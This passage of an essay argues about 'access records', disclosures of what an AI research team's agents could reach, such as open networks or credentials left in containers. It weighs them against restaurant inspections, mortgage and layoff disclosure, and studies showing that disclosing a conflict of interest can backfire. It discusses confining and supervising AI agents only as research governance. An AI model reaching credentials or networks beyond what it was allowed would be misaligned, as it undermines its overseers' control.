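The weakness of access reporting is that research teams write their own records. Outside researchers tested the face-analysis software and public inspectors grade the restaurants, so the companies in those cases couldn't leave out a bad result. A careful AI team that publishes its mistakes may attract all the criticism while a careless team publishes nothing. Independent checks would help, and so would requiring every team to report, because a missing report would then count against the team.

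#### An audience that can act

After reading an access record, a reviewer could ask for a safer set-up before a follow-up study, a funder could make a closed network a condition of the next grant, and a rival laboratory could check its own machines, as Anthropic did in 2026. It is hard to name a decision that depends on a general risk discussion.

The audience for most AI research has much less power than a restaurant's customers. People choosing a programming assistant have little reason to care what its developer's agents could reach during training, and the owner of a wiki full of agents' posts has no business to take elsewhere. Mortgage disclosure suggests another source of pressure. Few borrowers looked at the lending figures, but banks that wanted to merge took them seriously because regulators could use them in deciding whether to approve the merger. Conferences and funders have similar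 influence when they decide whether to accept a paper or award a grant.

Disclosure can also come too late to change behaviour. American employers must announce a mass layoff 60 days in advance, but the rule changes few decisions because employers have already made them by then. The access record of a single university study also comes too late to change how that study was run. A large AI company, like a restaurant, continues operating after it reports. It will run more agents and can still change how it confines them.

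Access records might do some good even without a powerful audience, as the toxic-release reports did, because someone has to check the facts to write them. Somebody has to search the container before writing "no credentials in reach", and may find a password there, whereas they could write that AI could be misused without inspecting anything.

### Can disclosure make behaviour worse?

Experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggest that disclosure can change behaviour for the worse. When advisers stood to gain from giving biased advice, telling recipients about this conflict of interest could make the advice more biased. Advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, or they may exaggerate strategically because they expect recipients to discount what they say. Recipients did not generally discount the advice enough,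 so disclosure could leave them worse off.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) then examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In an experiment on house prices, advisers inflated their recommendations much more when the people estimating the prices knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. The estimators again did not correct for this enough.

Later researchers have questioned how far these results apply outside the laboratory, where a dishonest adviser may lose clients or face punishment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harmful effect in some experiments. But they argue that the experiments most favourable to disclosure are often unrealistic too, because the adviser is obviously lying on purpose. A biased doctor may sincerely believe the advice,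 which makes the bias much harder for a patient to detect. Cain co-wrote the original papers and so isn't a neutral judge, but the criticism is reasonable.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) tested the point about reputation directly with an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins, and gained if clients thought a particular jar was worth more. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect, though disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

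These experiments are only loosely comparable to AI research. From a conflict-of-interest notice, the client learns the adviser's motive but still can't see how much the adviser has exaggerated. An access record describes the conduct itself, so a team that became careless would have to record the careless setting or lie about it. Strategic exaggeration also has no obvious equivalent in AI research, because a team gains nothing by loosening its network restrictions to make up for readers' scepticism.

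Moral licensing is a more plausible danger, especially with a general risk discussion. Researchers who have written a thoughtful page about misuse may feel that they have dealt with safety and pay less attention to the container. None of these experiments tested researchers in that position. The timing also differs. The advisers knew about the disclosure before they gave their advice, but most researchers write about risk after the experiment is finished, so licensing could affect only their next project.

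Ethics review before the experiments begin would remove that protection. A team that declared an open network in advance and heard no objection might feel entitled to supervise its agents less closely. The danger would be smaller if the reviewer could require a closed network and later check that the team had closed it.
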